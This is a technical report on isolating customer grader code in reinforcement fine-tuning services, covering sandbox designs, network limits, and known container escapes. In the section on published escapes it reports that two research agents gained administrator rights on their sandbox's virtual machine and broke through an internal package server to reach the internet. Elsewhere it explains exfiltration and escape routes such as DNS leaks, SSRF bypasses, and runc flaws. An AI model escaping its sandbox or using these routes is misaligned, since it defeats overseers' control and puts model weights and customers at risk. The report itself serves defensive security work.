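Fireworks AI's *Remote Environment Setup* describes a variant in which the credential travelled the other way. The customer's server ran the agent, and Fireworks started each rollout by sending a POST request to `/init` on that server. The request could include a Fireworks API key, which the server used to call the model. After the server logged that the rollout was complete, Fireworks fetched the record of model calls and ran the customer's scoring logic on it. Fireworks recommended an encrypted connection but did not list it as a requirement. Without encryption, anyone who could read the traffic could have taken the key.

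### When the customer chooses the address

An endpoint grader makes the provider's machines send requests to an address chosen by the customer. This exposes the provider to server-side request forgery, in which an attacker enters the address of an internal system and the provider's machine connects to it from inside the network, where that system may trust the caller. A common target is a cloud platform's metadata service, from which a virtual machine can fetch its own credentials.

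Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI publishes how it filters addresses, and no public report describes such an attack on an RFT service. Their interfaces still suggest what a provider has to guard against.

An attacker who points a grader endpoint at an internal system might learn only whether the address exists and how fast it responds. The reply has to contain a score, so an internal system's reply would normally count as a failed call. Tool endpoints can reveal more because the reply goes to the model, and Microsoft passes on even the contents of some error messages. The model could repeat the text in its answer, which then goes to the customer's grader. A provider that filters only grader addresses could therefore still expose internal systems' replies through tool endpoints.

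Custom headers add to the problem. The metadata services of Azure and Google Cloud require a particular header, partly because a forged request usually can't include it. Microsoft's preview forwards headers that the customer specifies. If it accepts any header and any address, the header requirement no longer protects the metadata service.

An attacker can get around a blocklist of internal addresses. The attacker's domain name can point to a harmless public address when the provider checks it and to an internal one when the provider connects. A public server can also redirect the request to an internal address. A careful provider would look up the name once, check the result, connect to exactly that address and refuse redirects. It would also send the requests from machines with no useful credentials and no route to internal systems, so that a mistake in the filter exposes nothing.

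The attacker could also enter the address of somebody else's server. Fifty requests per second of 1 MB each come to 400 megabits per second, enough to overwhelm many websites, and the traffic would come from the provider. Tobias reports that Langfuse blocks outgoing traffic from evaluators more to stop attackers from using its computers against others than to prevent leaks. An RFT provider with endpoint graders can't block the traffic, but it can require customers to prove that they control the server, for example by publishing a random code there before the job starts. It should also set its own limit on the request rate, since the limit in Microsoft's configuration is optional and the customer chooses it.

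Finally, an intruder who has broken into the machine that sends the requests could use this approved connection to copy out the model's weights. At 50 MB per second, a terabyte of weights could leave in under six hours, compared with more than eleven days at the one megabyte per second assumed earlier. Typical answers need far less capacity. In OpenAI's metrics record, the grader read about one kilobyte per answer, a thousandth of what Microsoft allows. A provider could set a lower limit for each job based on the length of its answers, and raise an alarm when traffic goes far beyond it.

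Bedrock avoids most of these problems because the customer specifies a Lambda function instead of a web address. Bedrock calls the function through Amazon's own interface, which checks permissions first. This is less flexible, but customers who need an outside server can call it from the function.

### A training loop on the customer's machine

In the fourth placement, the customer's program, rather than the provider, runs the training loop and calls the provider for each operation that needs the weights. The provider receives no grader and doesn't have to call one.

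In Fireworks AI's Training API, a Python program on the customer's computer loads the data and requests an answer to the question about France. Fireworks generates "Paris" on machines that hold a copy of the weights and sends it back. The customer's code compares the answer with the reference and scores it 1.0. The program then sends the text, split into tokens, to the trainer.

The next step depends on how much control the customer wants. With the function `forward_backward_custom`, the trainer calculates and returns the log-probability of each token. The customer's code combines these with the score into a loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. The code then sends back one gradient per token, which measures how the loss would change if that token became more likely. The trainer uses the gradients to calculate how each weight should change, and a call to `optim_step` applies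 the changes.

Under the textbook rule from earlier, the loss for an answer y with score r is

L = −(1/n)(r − r̄) Σₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the probability of the answer's token t. The gradient for each token is therefore −(r − r̄)/n. For the best of the four answers in the earlier example, that is −0.625/4, or about −0.16.

Numbers like these are much safer for a provider to accept than a program. The trainer can check that it received the right number of them and that each is finite. Some Python data formats can run code when a program opens them, as with the model files that Wiz used against Hugging Face, so a trainer should accept only formats that can't. Fireworks also runs a shared trainer for customers who train LoRA adapters, which are small sets of additional weights. It has to keep one customer's operations on that trainer from affecting another's model, but it does not publish how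 it does this.

With this placement, more information leaves the provider than with the others. The customer receives every answer and can receive the probability of every token, which would help a competitor imitate a proprietary model. The risk is smaller for Fireworks because it mostly trains models whose weights are already public, such as DeepSeek's.

Running the grader on the customer's computer moves all the risk of hostile grader code to the customer. That computer also holds the key to the training service. If the grader executes code that the model wrote, the customer needs a sandbox too. Google's *High-Performance Distributed RL on GKE Standard*, a guide for customers who run reinforcement learning on their own cloud clusters, includes steps for building separate software images for the GPU workers and for the isolated sandboxes that run untrusted evaluation code. A customer who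 grades on a laptop may not have this separation.

With Tinker, a training service from the AI company Thinking Machines, the customer's program also runs the training loop while the model runs on remote GPUs. Fireworks has published instructions for moving a Tinker loop to its own service. The instructions cover differences in data types, sampling and checkpoints, which suggests that the two services divide the work in much the same way.

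#### Why Fireworks changed placement

Fireworks AI stopped accepting new managed RFT jobs on 1 October 2026. Its *Changelog* (2026) describes the service as paused, while other documentation pages call it deprecated. Existing jobs could continue, and Fireworks kept serving models that customers had already trained. It directed everyone else to the Training API and said their evaluator logic would carry over.

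The company justified the move by pointing to the Training API's added capabilities. The API can update all the weights of most current models, whereas managed RFT trained only LoRA adapters. It also handles up to 524,000 tokens of context instead of 32,000, and supports other training methods. Fireworks AI's *Own your intelligence*, which announced general availability, also cites complaints from machine-learning teams about too little control over the training loop and poorly used computing capacity. It does not list security as a reason.

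The change also requires customers to write the rollout and training loop themselves, although Fireworks supplies ready-made recipes. Customers can no longer fine-tune 70 models on Fireworks, because only managed RFT could train them.

### Matching the placement to the job

Like string checks, preset graders can let a customer avoid supplying code. According to AWS's *RFT*, Amazon SageMaker offers preset graders for school mathematics, advanced mathematics and programming, and the customer selects one by name.

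A provider with proprietary weights and its own cloud platform should probably run custom grader code as a function in the customer's account by default. This keeps customers' code away from the training service, needs no shared keys and avoids calls to arbitrary addresses. A provider without such a platform has a harder choice between building a strong sandbox and accepting customers' endpoints, which it would call from a strongly isolated machine. The sandbox is more work, but it suits customers who can't operate a reliable server.

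| Placement | Choose it when | Who must contain hostile code | What leaves the provider | Most important precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's sandbox | The grader is short and needs no outside data, or the customer can't run a server | The provider | Scores and any logs the customer may see | Assume that code will escape, and leave nothing valuable within reach |
| Function in the customer's cloud account | The grader needs private data or outside services, and the customer uses the provider's cloud | The customer, with the cloud's function service isolating accounts from one another | Answers and dataset rows | Let the provider call only this function, and give the function only the permissions it needs |
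| Endpoint on the customer's server | The model needs the customer's tools, or grading depends on systems outside the provider's cloud | The customer | Answers, dataset rows and tool calls | Provider: call from an isolated machine and check every address. Customer: use a separate key for each job and a copy of the data |
| Loop on the customer's machine | The customer wants to control the algorithm and can maintain the code | The customer | Answers and, if requested, token probabilities | Provider: accept only data that can't run code. Customer: run model-written code in a sandbox |

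## Separating grader code from rollout workers and weights

A provider that runs customers' graders itself has to keep that untrusted code away from the machines that hold the weights. OpenAI does this by running Python graders in a remote sandbox. It runs only simple graders, such as string checks and text similarity, next to the training loop.

Where grader code runs depends on who wrote it. OpenAI wrote the string checks and similarity measures, and customers only fill in the settings, so this code can run alongside the trainer. Customers write the Python graders themselves, and these run in a sandbox. In its error metrics, OpenAI counts failures of the sandbox system separately from bugs in the grader, and gives network failures as a typical cause. Calls to a Python grader therefore almost certainly cross a network instead of going to a confined process on the trainer's own machine.

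Graders written by the provider also carry some risk. OpenAI's fuzzy matching uses RapidFuzz, an open-source library with a core in C++, where programming errors can corrupt memory. The library processes whatever the model writes, so a flaw in it could let a carefully constructed answer take over a process next to the trainer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) announced stronger isolation for research workloads that run untrusted code, and for software "that could be compromised while processing model outputs". By that standard, fuzzy matching should also run in a sandbox. OpenAI has not said whether it applies the standard to its RFT service.

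### What the providers leave unsaid

Microsoft says only that its Python graders run in a "constrained environment". Neither company names its sandbox technology or says whether customers share hosts, whether one sandbox grades several answers, or which networks a grader host can reach.

OpenAI's example of a Python grader has an `image_tag` of `2025-05-08`, which selects a fixed set of packages, so each sandbox presumably starts from a ready-made disk image. Ordinary containers, gVisor and virtual machines can all start from such an image, so we can't tell from the tag which of them OpenAI uses. A user's account from 2025, *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, reports that code in a Python grader can't call a language model, which is consistent with a sandbox that has no network access and no credentials for OpenAI's other services.

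OpenAI has published more about its research systems, where it runs code for its own training and evaluations. *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes clusters managed by Kubernetes, a system that distributes containers across machines, with gVisor as extra protection for "some higher-risk tasks". Access to the storage that held model weights required approval from more than one person. According to OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 incident, each training or evaluation run had its own containers until the incident. The company now requires virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted model code.

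Shortly before the incident, OpenAI engineer Bhardwaj (2026) gave a public talk on building sandboxes for AI agents, *From fork() to Fleet*, and advised starting with microVMs, which are virtual machines with very little supporting software. The technology news site The Stack took the talk as a description of OpenAI's existing practice, but the technical report describes containers, so it is safer to read the talk as a recommendation. OpenAI did not answer The Stack's questions about its sandboxes.

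None of these statements covers customers' graders. The answers in the right-hand column below are inferences.

| Question | Published evidence | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which technology confines the grader? | "Remote sandbox" at OpenAI, "constrained environment" at Microsoft | gVisor or a virtual machine, judging by OpenAI's research systems |
| Do customers share hosts? | None | Probably, because a host reserved for one small job would mostly sit idle |
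| Does one sandbox grade several answers? | None | Unknown |
| Can a grader host reach the training network? | Network failures can interrupt grading | Some connection exists, but its restrictions are unknown |

### How each method confines a program

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls memory, files and hardware. To open a file or start another program, a program must make a request to the kernel, called a system call. For example, a grader makes a system call when it opens a file named `words.txt`. If a system call can trigger a flaw in the kernel, a hostile program may gain control of the whole machine. Sandbox methods therefore differ mainly in which software handles the system calls.

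#### Containers

In an ordinary container, the host's kernel handles the call. Three kernel features restrict what the grader can do. Namespaces give it a separate view of the system, so `words.txt` refers to a file in the container's own directory tree and the host's files are hidden. Control groups (cgroups) limit its memory and processor time. A seccomp filter blocks system calls that the grader shouldn't need.

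All containers on a host nevertheless "share a single kernel instance", according to Google's *Sandbox2 Explained*. Stricter settings reduce the number of ways to attack that kernel, but Alibaba Cloud's *Sandboxed containers overview* warns that hardening a container does not prevent escapes through flaws in the host kernel.

A seccomp filter suits graders better than it suits AI agents. Nobody can predict every tool an agent will need, and Bhardwaj points out that a strict filter may block a legitimate tool and leave the user waiting for a new policy. OpenAI lets graders import only sixteen third-party packages, in fixed versions. The provider can therefore run each package's tests, record the system calls they make and block most of the others.

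#### gVisor

With gVisor, an open-source tool from Google, the grader's call goes to a program called the Sentry. The Sentry does the work of a kernel but runs as an ordinary process. It gets `words.txt` from the disk through a helper program called the Gofer.

An attacker who exploits a bug in the Sentry gains control of a process with few permissions. To take over the host, the attacker must also exploit a flaw in the host kernel, using only the few system calls the Sentry is allowed to make. The host kernel is still shared, but the grader no longer has direct access to it.

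#### MicroVMs

A virtual machine has its own complete kernel, which opens `words.txt` on a virtual disk. The processor's virtualisation features isolate the guest from the host, so an attacker who takes over the guest kernel controls only the virtual machine. The host handles the guest's requests to virtual devices, such as its disk.

A program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, sets up the guest and supplies these devices. QEMU, a widely used monitor, supports many kinds of device, and flaws in its device code have allowed code to escape the guest. Firecracker, which Amazon announced in 2018, supports only a few devices and is written in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Amazon uses Firecracker for its serverless services, so a customer's Lambda function already runs inside this kind of boundary.

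The processor, the device code, and KVM (the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines) remain shared. Bhardwaj recommends confining each device separately, so that the disk code has no network access and the network code can't read the disk. The provider can also leave the network card out of a Python grader's virtual machine, since the grader needs only a disk and a channel for the answer and the score.

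#### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is an instruction set with no instruction for making system calls. A program compiled to it can calculate within its own memory and call functions provided by its runtime, the software that executes it. The program can open `words.txt` only if the runtime provides a function for opening files.

*Training Large Language Models with Interpreter Feedback using WebAssembly* (2025) presents an open-source tool that tests model-written Python in this way. It uses a ready-made WebAssembly version of Python 3.12 and by default stops a program after ten billion operations, a limit called "fuel". The tests run on the same machine as the training. This is convenient for a team that trains a public model on its own hardware, but for a provider with proprietary weights, a single runtime bug could expose them. WebAssembly is more useful to such a provider as an additional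 layer of isolation on a separate host.

### Start-up time and packages

Starting a container takes little more than starting a program. A microVM has to boot a kernel, although designs like Firecracker are meant to boot quickly. The provider can hide most of the difference in startup time by starting sandboxes before it needs them.

Google's tutorial for reinforcement learning on its cloud uses gVisor to separate grader code from rollout workers and weights. A router assigns each request to a sandbox that is already running. This takes less than 200 milliseconds, excluding the time needed to start the sandbox.

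Based on OpenAI's metrics record, a small job producing about 2.2 answers per second would keep roughly six sandboxes busy at any moment. If each replacement took five seconds to start, another eleven would be starting up, so the provider would need about seventeen in total, plus some for peaks. A slow start therefore requires extra memory and processors but hardly delays training, so it is a weak reason to choose ordinary containers.

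Package support matters more. Several of OpenAI's sixteen packages, including numpy, scipy, pandas and the chemistry package RDKit, contain compiled machine code. Containers and microVMs run it unchanged. gVisor reimplements only part of what Linux offers, so the provider has to check that the packages work on it. For WebAssembly, somebody has to recompile each package first.

| Method | What answers system calls | What remains shared with the host | Start-up | Python packages |
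|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host kernel | The whole kernel | Fastest | All Linux packages |
| gVisor | The Sentry | The parts of the kernel that the Sentry uses | Under 200 ms from Google's pre-started pool | Most, after testing |
| MicroVM | A guest kernel | KVM, device code and the processor | Slower, because a kernel has to boot | All Linux packages |
| WebAssembly | Functions in the runtime | The runtime's process and everything it can reach | No kernel to boot | Only those compiled for it |

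A microVM is the best default for customers' graders. Bhardwaj lists its drawbacks as slow transitions between guest and host, awkward memory sharing, and difficult GPU access. These are problems for a service that runs long-running agents, but they hardly apply to a grader, which needs no GPU, runs briefly within a fixed memory limit, and spends most of its time computing inside the guest.

### Published escapes

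Docker and Kubernetes commonly start containers with runc. In November 2025 its developers fixed three flaws that could give a container full control of the host. According to CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025), all three allowed a container to write to protected files under `/proc`, where Linux exposes kernel settings.

One of them involves how runc hides a sensitive `/proc` file from a container, which is by covering it with `/dev/null`, an empty dummy file. If an attacker replaces `/dev/null` with a link to a kernel setting at the right moment, runc mounts that setting in the container and makes it writable. One such setting, `core_pattern`, can name a program for the kernel to run whenever another program crashes, so an attacker who changes it can have the host run a program of their choice.

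These attacks require starting containers with custom mounts. A customer who can submit only a Python function can't do that, so a grader service with fixed settings was probably much less exposed than a platform that accepts customers' containers. The same is probably true of a minor runc flaw from July 2026. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-41579* (2026) describes how a malicious container image could delete or create a few files with particular names on the host, though not under Docker.

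The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects containers to GPUs, has a worse record. The Hacker News' *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Flaw Allows Privilege Escalation on AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports that the flaw Wiz disclosed in 2025 received a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. TechNadu's *Critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit Vulnerability Allows Full Access to Host System* describes another escape, which bypassed NVIDIA's fix for an earlier one. A further flaw followed in July 2026. It could let an attacker run code and gain extra privileges by changing something after the toolkit checks it but before the toolkit uses it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists 1.19.1 as the fixed version.

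| Flaw | Software | Severity | What protects a grader host, besides the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three runc flaws, November 2025 | runc | 7.3 for the two whose workings CNCF describes | Customers can't choose mounts |
| CVE-2026-41579 | runc | 3.3 | Customers can't supply images |
| CVE-2025-23359 | NVIDIA Container Toolkit | 8.3 | No GPU, so no toolkit |
| CVE-2025-23266 | NVIDIA Container Toolkit | 9.0 | No GPU, so no toolkit |
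| CVE-2026-24260 | NVIDIA Container Toolkit | High | No GPU, so no toolkit |

You can't rank the sandbox methods by counting advisories, because researchers look hardest at the most widely used software. Virtual machines have had escapes too. The list is more useful as a guide to what a provider can leave out.

OpenAI's incident shows that a sandbox can fail without any published flaw. On 9 July 2026, two OpenAI research agents independently gained full administrator rights on the virtual machine around their sandbox. OpenAI's network controls then kept one of them off the internet until it broke through the internal server for software packages. According to the technical report, agents had been exploiting the package server since May, and the sandbox also failed in July. The Stack had written earlier, based on the first disclosures, that the design of the sandboxes was not the problem.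 A grader sandbox doesn't need a package server, because every permitted package is already in its image.

### Hosts without GPUs or checkpoints

Leaving GPUs out of grader hosts removes the NVIDIA toolkit and also prevents rollout workers from running there by accident. Clusters usually assign work to any machine with room, so a grader host with a GPU may eventually receive a rollout worker with a copy of the weights. A host without a GPU can't run that worker, even if someone makes a mistake in the scheduling rules.

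A GPU would also weaken the virtual machine. Bhardwaj explains that the usual virtual graphics device is designed for display, so a guest that needs the GPU for computation generally gets direct access to the hardware. Unless the GPU can be divided into separate instances, only one sandbox can use it at a time.

Checkpoints can also reach a grader host through shared storage, a route that is easier to overlook. Training clusters often mount one storage area on every machine so that all of them can load and save the model. The project *Training a Golang Expert SLM with NemoRL & Ray on GKE* trains a small public model to write Go programs. Its training cluster mounts a storage bucket containing the base model, checkpoints and code on every pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs containers. The server that tests the model's programs is configured separately, and a provider with secret weights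 would have to make sure that this configuration doesn't include the mount.

No sandbox method protects weights that the provider makes available inside the sandbox. If a microVM has a checkpoint directory attached, the grader can read the weights without escaping, and making the directory read-only doesn't prevent theft. Lecture slides from UT Austin call every mount and socket that a sandbox receives "a capability grant", and advise replacing each one instead of passing it through. If a grader needs a word list, the provider should copy it into the image instead of mounting the shared directory.

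### What the grader gets to see

The weights aren't the only thing to keep from a grader. A rollout contains more than the answer, and OpenAI passes on only part of it:

| Argument | Field | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| `sample` | `output_text` | The answer as a string |
| `sample` | `output_json` | The answer as structured data, if the job specifies a response format |
| `sample` | `output_tools` | The model's tool calls |
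| `sample` | `choices` | The answer in the format of OpenAI's chat interface |
| `sample` | `output_audio` | Encoded audio and a transcript |
| `item` | The customer's own field names | Values from the dataset row |

The list has no field for hidden reasoning, the text a model such as o4-mini writes before its answer, which OpenAI doesn't show to customers. `choices` could contain more than the answer, but OpenAI says it has the same structure as in the chat interface, which doesn't return o4-mini's reasoning as text. For reasoning, the training metrics include only the number of tokens. Graders therefore very probably never receive the reasoning, although OpenAI doesn't say so outright.

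In the sample job, this leaves out the reasoning, which was about 97% of what the model wrote. The metrics record shows 1,668,339 reasoning tokens for the graded answers, and the average length of all 510 answers, reasoning included, implies 1,721,761 tokens in total. A provider that passed complete rollouts to its graders would give customers' code a large amount of text that competitors could use to imitate the model.

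### A reference design

The following design combines these points with general security engineering. No provider has published one like it for customers' graders.

```text
TRAINING ACCOUNT              GRADING ACCOUNT

rollout worker --answer, row--> broker --answer, row--> sandbox
trainer        <----score------ broker <----score------ sandbox
```

Grader hosts should run in their own cloud account, without GPUs, shared storage or permissions in the training account. An attacker who escapes from the sandbox then has to get through a second boundary to reach the weights. The two boundaries should not depend on the same software. If one Kubernetes cluster manages both the rollout workers and the grader hosts, for example, an attacker who gains control of the cluster gets past both boundaries.

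A broker, which is a small service between the two sides, carries the messages. The training system connects to the broker and the broker connects to the sandbox. Network rules refuse connections in the opposite direction, so a grader can never start a conversation with the trainer. For the answer "Paris", the broker would send this message:

```json
{
  "call_id": "7f3a9c",
  "sample": {"output_text": "Paris"},
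  "item": {"reference_answer": "Paris"}
}
```

The broker should build this message from a list of permitted fields. If it instead forwarded the training system's internal record with the secret fields deleted, a developer who added a secret field and forgot to update the deletion step would leak it to the grader. `call_id` is a random value that lets the broker match the score to the rollout without revealing the job or training step to the grader.

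The broker also needs to run on separate machines from the graders. If it shared a host with them, an attacker who escaped a grader's sandbox could read and alter every customer's messages, much as Wiz's researchers did with a shared queue at Replicate. The broker handles text from the model and replies from untrusted code, so it should process both as little as possible. It can copy the model's answer as a string and check that the grader's reply is a valid number.

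The sandbox gets no credentials, for training or anything else. Cloud platforms supply credentials automatically, as Langfuse found with Lambda, so deleting passwords from the image is not enough. Google's tutorial blocks the network address from which a sandbox could request the host's credentials. However, the rule as printed applies to pods with a particular label, which the sandbox template doesn't set. The platform may add the label, but anyone who copies the example should test the block by requesting the address from inside a sandbox. The grader host itself needs a few permissions, for instance to download images, and these should allow nothing beyond those tasks.

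Each sandbox should serve only one customer. The provider can start sandboxes in advance with only Python and the packages installed, then load a customer's grader when the first answer arrives. After that, the sandbox must not return to the common pool. Several customers' microVMs can share a host if the provider accepts that one escape could expose all of those customers. A dedicated host is worth the cost for a customer with medical records or similar data.

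Finally, the provider destroys the sandbox after every answer so that a grader can't leave behind a changed file, a background process or a variable in memory. This also means that the same answer gets the same score no matter which answers came before it, unless the grader uses randomness or the time.

Bhardwaj describes a way to do this with less copying and storage. With a copy-on-write file system, a new virtual disk initially shares all its data with the base image, and the system stores only the parts that change. A provider can therefore give each answer a fresh disk containing all sixteen packages without copying them, and delete the few changed parts afterwards.

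If that is still too expensive, the provider can keep one sandbox for a whole job. Other customers remain safe, because everything in the sandbox belongs to the same customer. But one answer may affect the score of the next, which is a serious problem when the grader runs code that the model wrote.

### Open training systems that use a remote sandbox

Several open training systems score answers on separate machines, and their code shows how the connection to those machines works. These systems are designed for teams that train their own models and trust their own scoring code, so they confine only the code that the model writes.

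In the Go project, the model runs on GPU machines and a reward server runs on ordinary ones under gVisor. For each answer, a training worker sends the server two things, the model's text and the tests for that problem. The server compiles the program, runs the tests and replies with a score:

| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| No usable code | −1.0 |
| Program doesn't compile | 0.1 |
| Tests fail | 0.3 |
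| Tests take too long | 0.0 |
| All tests pass | 1.0 |

The reply contains a score, a log and timings, but the worker uses only the score, which it first converts to a number. If the call fails, the score is 0. This is close to the narrow exchange in the reference design.

The server isolates answers from each other less strictly. It creates a new directory for each answer but runs all the programs in the same container. A program could leave a process running or change a file that the compiler uses for later answers. gVisor protects the rest of the cluster from such a program, but not the scores of later answers.

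Google's tutorial gives each answer a separate sandbox and calls `delete_sandbox` when the test ends. A comment in the code describes this as releasing the sandbox "back to the pool", which suggests reuse instead of deletion, so a provider that adapts the code should check that the next answer gets a new sandbox. The example's router also accepts requests without authentication, so in a service with many customers, any compromised program that can reach the router could request sandboxes.

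Sandbox Fusion is a separate service for running model-written code that users can connect to verl, an open-source reinforcement learning library. nano-verl's *Sandbox Fusion Example* (2025) uses a web address ending in `/run_code`, allows up to 256 requests at once and limits each sandbox to 1,024 MB of memory by default. Moving the tests to a remote service with more processors shortens the scoring stage by 10–30%, so separation can speed up training as well as protect it.

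The strength of the boundary depends on how the user installs the service. ms-enclave's *Volcengine Cloud Sandbox (SandboxFusion)* describes a stateless sandbox and gives a single Docker command to start it. With Docker's usual settings, that command runs the service in an ordinary container, which shares the host's kernel regardless of any further protection the service applies to each program inside.

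An RFT provider can't adopt any of these systems unchanged, because its customers write the scoring code too. In Google's tutorial, a function named `evaluate_rollout` runs in the same cluster as the training. It extracts the model's script, sends it to the sandbox and awards 1.0 if the script runs without an error. If the provider let customers replace this function with their own, their code would run next to the weights, and only the model's code would be sandboxed. The whole function therefore has to move to the other side of the broker, and a grader that runs model-written code then needs a second sandbox inside the first or beside it.

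## Setting network, file and resource limits

A grader can do harm without escaping its sandbox, by sending data out over the network, filling the host's disk or holding up a training step. The limits that OpenAI and Microsoft publish for their Python graders differ only in the number of processor cores.

| Resource | OpenAI | Microsoft | What the limit prevents | Legitimate graders it rules out |
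|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Under 256 kB | 256 KB | Uploads of large programs and data files | Those with a long built-in word list or a trained classifier |
| Network | No access | No access | Leaks, attacks on other systems, downloads of more code | Those that query a database, search the web or call a language model |
| Running time | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | Endless loops that stall training | Long simulations and large test suites |
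| Memory | 2 GB | 2 GB | One grader crowding out others on the host | Those that load a large model or knowledge base |
| Disk | 1 GB | 1 GB | A full disk on the host | Those that unpack a large code repository |
| Processor | 2 cores | 1 core | One grader slowing down others | Those that need many cores to finish in time |

Most graders stay far below these limits. The grader for the question about France is less than 300 bytes long and runs in a tiny fraction of a second. Customers can also work around some restrictions. If a grader needs a database record, the customer can include it in the dataset row. Customers can also combine the grader with a model grader when part of the grading requires a language model.

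### Enforcing the limits

The size limit keeps uploads manageable but doesn't restrict what code the grader runs. Python can execute text as code, so a grader can run text from the dataset with a call such as `exec(item["program"])`. OpenAI accepts training files with up to 50,000 rows, which leaves room for a very large program. A provider that scans only the grader's source for suspicious code would miss code stored in the dataset.

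The time and memory limits also protect the host from the model's answers. Suppose a mathematics grader evaluates each answer as a formula, and the model writes `10**10**10`. Python then tries to calculate a number with ten billion digits, which would take up more than 4 GB. The grader hits one of the two limits, and other graders on the host keep running.

A grader that works on one company's service may fail on the other's. For example, a grader that keeps two cores busy for 90 seconds at OpenAI needs about 180 seconds on Microsoft's single core and times out. Neither company says how it scores a timeout. OpenAI gives a 0 for exceptions and invalid results, so it probably does the same for timeouts. At both companies, the job fails if the grader causes too many errors.

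Timeouts can also make scores unfair. On a busy host, a grader that normally takes 110 seconds may take 125 and time out, so a correct answer scores 0. The provider can reduce this problem by limiting processor time and setting a longer limit on elapsed time to catch programs that only wait. OpenAI applies its limit to "the grading execution itself", which suggests that starting the sandbox doesn't count.

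The provider has to enforce each limit from outside the sandbox, because hostile code can switch off a timer that runs in its own process. It can also get around a limit on a single process by starting more processes. Linux control groups prevent this by applying a limit to all the sandbox's processes together. They can also cap the number of processes, which stops a fork bomb, a program that keeps starting copies of itself until the machine can't start any more.

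Neither company publishes a limit on the number of processes or files. A provider should limit both, because a million empty files take up little disk space but can still use up all the entries a file system has for files.

### What the time limit costs

Two minutes per answer can make a training step long and expensive. If all 501 calls in the step from OpenAI's metrics record had taken the full 120 seconds, running them one at a time would have taken 16.7 hours. Assuming 50 could run in parallel, they would have taken eleven rounds, or 22 minutes.

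According to OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API*, customers pay $100 per hour of training on o4-mini, including the time spent on grading. The 22 minutes would therefore cost about $37. The result depends heavily on the assumed number of parallel calls:

| Calls at once | Time to grade 501 answers | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7 hours | $1,670 |
| 6 (the average estimated from the metrics record) | 2.8 hours | $280 |
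| 50 | 22 minutes | $37 |
| 501 | 2 minutes | $3 |

For comparison, the whole step in the metrics record took 732 seconds and would have cost about $20. Some grading can overlap with sampling, so slow graders would add slightly less to the bill than the table shows.

Microsoft pauses a job once training and grading have cost $5,000. Grading alone would reach that amount in the 18th step at OpenAI's hourly rate, with six calls running at once. If the customer resumes the job, Microsoft applies no further cost limit.

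Running more grader calls in parallel saves the customer money but requires more machines from the provider. Fifty parallel graders at OpenAI's resource limits would occupy 100 cores and 100 GB of memory for one job.

A better solution is to let customers set a shorter limit for each grader. PrairieLearn's *External Grading* describes this approach for a teaching platform that runs university students' code. The limit is 30 seconds by default, and instructors can raise it to 10 minutes or lower it. With a 10-second limit, the 501 calls, run 50 at a time, would take at most 110 seconds and cost at most about $3. Fireworks AI advised its customers to aim for evaluations that take "seconds, not minutes".

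By the same figures, a paying customer would gain nothing by mining cryptocurrency in a grader. At OpenAI, 501 calls of two minutes on two cores provide about 33 core-hours for $37, which is more than a dollar per core-hour, while cloud companies typically charge a few cents. Someone using a stolen account, however, doesn't pay the bill. OpenAI also let customers test graders outside a training job, and its hourly price covers only the training loop. A provider with a similar test interface should limit how often each customer can call it.

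### What "no network access" has to cover

A program can leak data through name lookups even when ordinary outgoing connections are blocked. Before a program connects to a web address, it gets the matching numerical address from a DNS server. Suppose hostile code looks up `4a6f.attacker.example`. The provider's DNS server doesn't have the answer, so it sends the query to the attacker's server, which receives the text `4a6f`. The reply can carry instructions back to the sandbox.

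A single DNS lookup can carry roughly 140 bytes, so sending the two-kilobyte key from the earlier example would take about fifteen lookups. AWS had advertised "complete isolation with no external access" for the code sandbox mentioned earlier, but BeyondTrust (2026) found that code inside it could still make public DNS queries, which was enough to give an attacker an interactive command line in the sandbox. AWS had fixed the problem by late April 2026.

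The block must also cover the addresses where cloud machines get their credentials. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, runs model-written code in sandboxes on a platform called Hawk. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* lists two such addresses that Hawk always blocks on its Kubernetes clusters. Amazon's virtual machines use 169.254.169.254, and containers in Amazon's Kubernetes service can use 169.254.170.23. A provider that blocks only the first, better-known address could leave the second open.

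According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*, credentials for the default role in a starter kit for Amazon's sandbox could give full access to the account's stored secrets and read access to all its storage buckets.

Finally, the grader must not reach internal services or other sandboxes. METR blocks its sandboxes from the surrounding private network and from each other. It warns that the rules separating sandboxes apply only to the sender, and that the shared part of the cluster they run in is not a security boundary. An RFT provider should therefore also configure its internal services to refuse connections from grader hosts, so that a mistake in the sender's rules doesn't give a grader access to them.

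The simplest way to block all these routes is to give the sandbox no network card. METR does this by default for virtual machines in its strict mode when a task doesn't need a network. Programs inside can still connect to each other through the machine's local address, so a grader could start a small web server and test it. The clock may drift because the machine can't reach a time server, but this hardly matters for a sandbox that lasts two minutes.

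### Why a list of allowed hosts is weaker

If a grader needs only one or two outside services, the provider can restrict it to a list of allowed hosts. This can hinder a tampered package or an attack by the model. It doesn't protect against a hostile customer, because only the customer knows which hosts the grader needs, and they can name their own server.

Data can also leak through a trusted host. METR sends its strict sandboxes' requests through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks each request before forwarding it. For most allowed hosts, the proxy accepts only request types meant for reading, with at most one byte of content. METR acknowledges that data can still leave in the path, query or headers of such a request. For example, a program could request `https://allowed.example/search?q=` followed by a stolen key. An attacker could then get the key if they can see what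 the host receives, perhaps because the host publishes its search terms.

The proxy needs careful design, because a mistake in its checks could give a program a way out, as the weakness in OpenAI's package server did. METR's version resolves `..` in paths before checking them, so that a program can't disguise a forbidden path. It also removes headers that could make a server treat a read request as something else, and refuses host names that point to private addresses.

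Allowlists also tend to grow. To download from Hugging Face, for example, METR's users must allow two additional hosts that serve the files. If a user instead allows a range of IP addresses, the range may include a server that forwards traffic to many unrelated sites.

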